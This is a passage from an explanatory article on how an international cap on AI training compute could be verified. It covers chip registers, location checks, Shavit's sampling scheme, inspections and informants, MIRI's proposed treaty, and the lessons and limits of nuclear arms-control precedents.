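If better methods cut the compute needed for the same capability a hundredfold, 32 chips, which fit in four servers, would be enough. By the earlier formula, a cut that large would take 4.2 years if efficiency improved threefold a year, 2 years if it improved tenfold and 1.1 years if it improved sixtyfold. A state could also use fewer chips by training for longer. Over a full year, 800 chips could do the work that 3,200 do in three months.

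The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends verifying AI through its hardware, partly because large-scale development is detectable. The largest runs at any given time are detectable, but the runs a cap is meant to prevent are becoming harder to detect.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's task into four parts. Inspectors have to establish that declared work is what the developer says it is, that it obeys the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. Anyone trying to cheat will choose the check that is easiest to evade, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activity on thousands of chips over several months, so the methods cover a training run on 3,200 chips but not necessarily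 one on 32.

Several of the checks don't yet exist in a form that would stop a determined state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms as usable now, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), needing research, or speculative. It does not rate human sources, so the last row follows Baker and colleagues.

| Check | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
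| Register of chips from factory to owner | Near-term | Chips sold before it began |
| Location from signal delays | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research | Stolen keys |
| Recognising training from outside | Usable now if the operator cooperates; near-term otherwise | Disguised work |
| Re-running samples of declared training | Needs research | Faked records |
| On-site inspection | Usable now | Takes many people |
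| Power and heat monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | Can't identify AI work by itself |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Ready or nearly so | Small, loyal teams |

### Counting chips and confirming where they are

The count of chips would start at the factories. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which shaped much of the later work on verification, estimated that fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips. Inspectors could watch the key machines by video. Other companies cut and package the silicon, so each company in the chain would sign for what it received, and the last to sign would answer for anything missing. A register would then link each chip's serial number to its owner, and inspectors would ask to see chips chosen at random.

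The register has to be almost complete. If the world has ten million AI chips, a register that misses one in a thousand leaves out 10,000, enough for three training runs of 10^25 FLOP at once. New chips are fairly easy to register because so few factories make them. Chips already sold are much harder to find, and the smuggled ones in China have no accurate paperwork to trace them by.

A register also doesn't show whether a chip is still where its owner says it is. Servers at known places can check this by sending the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and replies to several servers narrow down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several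 years.

Anyone who extracted the key could have another machine answer in the chip's place. It is also hard to tell whether a chip that doesn't answer is hidden, broken or switched off. Barnett suggests that governments should require new chips to prove their location in order to work.

Inspectors could do the same job without waiting for new chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe inspectors visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because such sites may be hard to detect and the chip supply chain is narrow.

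### Telling training from other work

Many chips in a monitored data centre would be running finished models, which a cap on training allows, so inspectors would have to distinguish training from this permitted use, preferably without reading the company's code. Training draws power steadily and moves a lot of data between chips, and Ansari reports that software using such signs identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested how well this works when operators try to disguise training. Even among honest operators, a 5% error rate could mean about 50 false alarms each time inspectors checked 1,000 data centres. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to recognise, because the model spends much of it producing answers, just as it would for customers.

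A physical restriction might be more reliable. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving a group of chips, 128 in their example, fast internal links but a very slow link to everything outside. Serving customers needs little outside capacity, since a word of text is only a few bytes. Training across several groups normally requires them to exchange an adjustment for every parameter. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes per adjustment, one exchange is 200 gigabytes, as much data as tens of billions of words.

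Developers could still train a model on the 128 chips alone. At the speed assumed above, the chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, so groups of this size would work for a cap of 10^25 FLOP but not for a much lower one. Developers are also getting better at spreading a training run over many small sites, which weakens this restriction and every check that relies on finding one large cluster.

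### Shavit's sampling scheme

Shavit proposed a way to check what chips have been doing without watching them all the time:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses the work and copies the part of the model held in memory. It then stores a hash of the copy, a short code that nobody could practically produce from different data.
2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data in order, the settings, and copies of the model saved along the way.
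3. Inspectors choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes.
4. The developer produces the training record that matches each hash. Inspectors re-run a few short stretches of the training and check that they get nearly the same result.

The re-running would take place on a small group of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection. Inspectors would learn whether the record was genuine and how much compute the run had used, but they wouldn't see the model or its data.

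Random sampling works because a large run uses many chips. If a run used a share q of all the chips, the chance that s randomly chosen chips include none of them is (1 − q)^s. To catch the run with probability p, inspectors need

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

Shavit adds a correction for chips that happened not to store a hash at the right time. The table shows the results for a world with ten million chips as fast as an H100, if inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end.

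| Size of the forbidden run | Chips to inspect each year |
|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP, as for GPT-3 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, as for Google's PaLM | 300,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 77,000 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 6,000 |

Faster chips make verification harder because a cheat needs fewer of them. If chips were three times as fast as an H100, inspectors looking for runs of 10^25 FLOP would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector could examine 1,000, the work would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

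This number is manageable, but it grows as algorithms become more efficient. If methods become ten times as efficient, the cap has to fall to a tenth of its level to cover the same capability, and the agency needs about 2,300 inspectors. Another tenfold improvement raises that to about 23,000, and they would have to examine every chip in the world more than twice a year.

The re-running also needs more research. Researchers have found ways to fake the records used in an earlier version of the method, and a state might use more compute on a convincing fake than on the forbidden run. Shavit suggests making developers file a hash of their data and settings before training begins, when they can't yet know what the chips will record. It is not clear how to do this for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its data during training.

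Even if all the declared work is genuine, the same chips may also have done undeclared work. Baker and colleagues would use power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computing a data centre had done and compare this with the declared total. But in a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 5% margin of error in the estimate could hide the work of 5,000 chips, more than enough for a 90-day training run of 10^25 FLOP.

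### Inspectors, satellites and informants

On-site inspection needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart argue that giving inspectors generous access can often make up for technical checks that aren't ready. Barnett notes that in the extreme case a state could disconnect its chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. That would be convincing, but the state would lose all the economic value of running AI on them.

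Inspectors can only visit sites they know about. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 3,200 chips draw about 4.5 megawatts, and satellites with infrared cameras may be able to detect the heat. But a group of 32 draws about 45 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building could supply. Power use also doesn't reveal what the chips are for, since a climate simulation can look much like a training run. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, because a state could put a data centre underground or inside another kind of building.

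People may be the best source of information about hidden sites. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between inspectors and staff, anonymous reporting and cash rewards. The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know. If each has a 1% chance of reporting a violation, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is 94% with 287 people, the number OpenAI credited with work on GPT-4, but only 18% with 20. A government would also choose those 20 carefully and watch them, and it will need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the research.

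Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's help. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Smaller states would have to rely on what the larger ones chose to tell them.

### The six layers

Baker and colleagues organise the checks into six layers. Each could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a cheat who got past one would still face the others:

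- security features built into AI chips, which record what the chips do
- network taps, separate devices that sample the data passing between chips
- power meters and other sensors, combined with re-running samples of the work
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The built-in features would give the most detail but are the hardest to trust, because the state under inspection owns the chips and may have influenced their design. Intel counted 55 security flaws found in 2024 in comparable technology from Intel and AMD. Replacing four million flawed H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Network taps and sensors avoid some of these problems, since both sides can examine the devices and fit them to existing chips. However, the most powerful taps would require changes to the hardware around the chips.

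Ansari thinks the protection doesn't have to be perfect. Even a powerful state would find it impractical to open and alter thousands of chips one by one, so it may be enough for tampering to leave marks that an inspector can find. A hidden flaw added during design or manufacturing is a greater danger, because every chip would have it.

The technical layers would also arrive late. Ansari cites an estimate that built-in mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, for a total of at least five and a half years. If the compute needed for a capability fell threefold a year, a run that takes 3,200 chips today would take about eight by then. An agreement signed soon would have to rely mainly on inspectors and human sources at first, and algorithmic progress would have to slow for it to last.

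### MIRI's proposed agreement

A team at MIRI has drafted a treaty that tries to deal with both problems (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. Training DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B each took about four or five times the upper limit, so the treaty would bar new models on the scale of some that companies now release for free.

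Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them at a monitored site. The coalition would track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones. Scher and colleagues argue that old chips would matter even if they soon became a small share of the total, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored. People could go on using existing models. The coalition would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions at first, and could eventually act to disrupt a forbidden project.

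At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so the allowance for small owners would do little to weaken the ban at first. It would undermine the lower limit, however, because the same chips would pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days without anyone monitoring them. More efficient algorithms would eventually weaken the ban too. If efficiency improved threefold a year, then after about a year and a half, a year-long run on 16 chips could match a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today. If it improved tenfold a year, such a run could do so after eight months of progress.

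The treaty's limits on research are meant to slow gains in algorithmic efficiency. Inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods in the medium-sized training runs it permits, and an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. Scher and colleagues expect that without such restrictions, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

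Baker and colleagues have the more modest aim of using verification to watch the most capable systems while others prepare defences. They don't think it can enforce a fixed compute limit indefinitely. Scher and colleagues reply that some threats, possibly including biological weapons, may be too hard to defend against, so the limit might have to last for decades. A limit lasting decades would need research restrictions, though one meant to give defenders two years could perhaps do without them if it started with a large enough margin.

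### What would make the agreement unworkable

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett takes this treaty as the model and asks what could make it impossible. He lists 15 developments and judges how hard each would be to reverse. The table shows some of them.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; a new kind of AI that needs far less compute; the training or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
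| Difficult | Large numbers of untracked chips; chip production in many more places; society's dependence on AI |
| Reversible | Tricks that defeat chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspection; weak enforcement |

A dangerous model is hard to undo because a developer cannot prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy, even if it has. Training leaves copies on many chips and in many saved files.

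Negotiations could make the chip problem worse, because a state that expects a ban has a reason to stockpile chips first. Barnett sees no clear sign that would let governments know they had waited too long, so he wants them to act early. For example, they could steer small buyers towards renting computing power from large cloud companies, which would keep the chips in a few places.

These are one researcher's judgements, and MIRI wants a treaty of this kind. But governments could find the early steps useful without sharing that goal, because a state that only wanted to slow AI development or enforce safety rules would also need to know where the chips are.

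### The comparison with nuclear inspections

Supporters of verification often point to the START treaties on nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union concluded the first in 1991, after nine years of intermittent negotiation. Despite deep mistrust, they told each other where their nuclear bases were and let each other inspect nuclear sites. According to Shavit, Russia put up with random inspections of its missiles because in return it could be certain the Americans were keeping to the same limits. So rivals will accept a good deal of intrusion if they get enough in return.

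START inspectors counted large objects, such as missiles, whose destructive power did not rise each year. An overlooked chip, however, becomes more useful as training methods improve. If a state hides 1% of its chips and efficiency improves tenfold a year, in two years those chips will be able to train any model that the whole stock could have trained at the start. An AI treaty would therefore need either a much more complete count than START did or a way to slow improvement in training methods.

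Delay also matters more for an AI treaty. If negotiations took nine years and the compute needed for a given capability fell even threefold each year, it would fall almost 20,000-fold before anyone signed.

Border guards can also detect nuclear material by its radiation, whereas chips give off nothing distinctive. And inspectors with access to training records might learn a company's methods, while counting missiles teaches them little about how to build one. If those methods leaked, developers everywhere would need less compute to train a dangerous model. Shavit's isolated chips are meant to prevent such leaks, but they work only if both sides trust them.

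The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a less encouraging precedent. It probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea joined and later left. Most people would call that a partial success, but a similar record for AI would not be enough for Scher and colleagues, because they believe that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone.

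### What states would have to accept

Under a strict agreement, a government would give rivals a list of its AI chips and let foreign inspectors into its data centres, including military ones. It would allow its servers to be fitted with devices that a rival had helped design. Its companies would submit samples of their work to be re-run, and inspectors would question their engineers. Under MIRI's plan, the government would also keep track of its AI researchers. Some proposals would go further and let an outside authority switch off chips remotely.

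Critics doubt that states would agree to this. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist remote switches, which would give great power to the few countries that make the chips, above all the United States. Even the designers of one such system concede that governments would see fully automatic checks as a violation of sovereignty, and Barnett himself thinks leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspection today. Mueller, another critic, argues that AI computing is too much like other computing to be governed separately, and that trying to do so would require unrealistic control over computing in general.

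An honest state might also refuse, for good reasons, to let inspectors into a military data centre that contains nothing forbidden, but its rivals couldn't tell whether it was hiding a violation. Shavit adds that, judging by the history of arms control, the strictest checks may make states less likely to comply.

A crisis could make governments more willing to accept inspection. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001, as threats that quickly led to cooperation, in the first case even between rivals. They also suggest making inspection more acceptable by, for example, hiring inspectors from third countries. Barnett adds that satellite images, power records and supply chain paperwork might partly replace visits to sensitive sites. Those substitutes could work reasonably well for a site with 3,200 chips but would be nearly useless for one with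 32. As more efficient algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for training, states would therefore have to accept more intrusive inspection to get the same assurance.
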